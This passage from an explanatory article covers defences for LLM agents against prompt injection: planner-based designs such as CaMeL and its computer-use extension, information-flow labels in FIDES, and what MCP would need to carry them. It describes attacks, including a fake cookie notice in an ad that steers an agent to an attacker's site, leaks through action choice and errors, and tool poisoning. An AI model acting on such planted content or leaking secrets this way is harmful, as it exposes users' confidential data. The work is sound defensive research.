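*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model never sees the screen, so it must plan in advance for everything that might appear there. Its plans averaged 213 lines with about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

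Attackers could no longer add steps, but they could make the agent take a branch already in the plan. In one attack, Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues had left out rules on data flow because such rules are hard to write for clicks. A rule for an email tool can check the recipient, but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen at the time.

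### Leaks through the choice of action

Even with correct labels, an agent can reveal a secret through its actions. Suppose Maria says, "If the contract price is above 5,000 dollars, ask the supplier for a meeting." The meeting request contains nothing confidential, but a supplier who knew of the instruction could tell that the price was above 5,000 dollars. An agent can leak information in the same way by choosing among fixed web pages, and such leaks can add up over many actions.

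FIDES guarantees only what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data doesn't flow directly into a place where outsiders can read it. Preventing indirect leaks too would mean forbidding almost every action that outsiders can observe once the agent has read anything confidential. The researchers consider this too restrictive and point out that web browsers make the same compromise.

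While the planning model can't read planted text, an attacker has no way to give it a code, so would find it hard to exploit the gap systematically. The danger grows if the planning model opens untrusted text, or if the user's own task contains many branches that depend on secrets. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python because errors can redirect a program while it is running, which makes the flow of information hard to analyse in advance. If a secret value determines whether an error occurs, someone who notices that the program has stopped learns something about the secret.

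Information-flow control also depends on trustworthy tools. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so their guarantee doesn't cover tool poisoning. Labels wouldn't have exposed postmark-mcp either, because it added the secret recipient after receiving the email. Labels could help against a backdoored model, since the check before each call doesn't depend on the model behaving as intended.

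### What MCP would have to carry

In 2025 Willison observed that CaMeL did not help people who themselves combine tools from different sources. The developer of a single product can label all its data and write all its rules, but an MCP host receives results from servers that other companies run. For the rules to work there, MCP would have to carry several kinds of information between host and server.

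Each result would need labels for its source and permitted readers, preferably on individual parts as well as the whole. Each call would need labels on its inputs, so that the server could use them when labelling its answer. Each tool would need a policy on what it may receive, and a tool that posts to a group would need a way to look up the group's members.

Microsoft's prototype stores both the labels and the policies in _meta, MCP's existing general-purpose metadata field. Software that doesn't recognise the entries ignores them, which keeps older clients working. But even if a server labels a contract correctly, a client that ignores the label can still send the contract anywhere. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol blog, such metadata can't change how off-the-shelf clients behave.

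The servers would also have to identify people in the same way. One service may list a contract's readers by email address, while others list people by internal account number or public username. Unless the host can match these, it can't tell whether Bob on Teams is the Bob who may read the contract. The host should also count the company that runs a server as a recipient of every call to it. Otherwise it might find no other recipients for Maria's freight enquiry and approve it, even though the freight company would receive the price.

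A dishonest server can supply false labels, so the host has to decide which servers' labels to accept and assign cautious labels to everything else. Microsoft suggests treating results as untrusted if the tool deals with the outside world ("open-world") and as private if it requires a login. These guesses are safe but crude. For example, Outreach marks all its tools as open-world, so every result for a logged-in customer would be labelled both untrusted and private, and a host might then ask for approval each time the agent tried to send anything.

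Microsoft has released a gateway that adds more precise labels to existing servers, but for each tool a developer has to define the structure of its results, write a function that assigns the labels and choose or write a policy. Microsoft plans to develop a proposal with the MCP community. For now, GitHub's server sends labels only if the user turns them on, and the experimental version of GitHub's Copilot command-line agent enforces rules only for selected GitHub tools. The agent could stop a private file from reaching a public issue, but it wouldn't yet protect a session like Maria's, which combines email, company files and a freight service.
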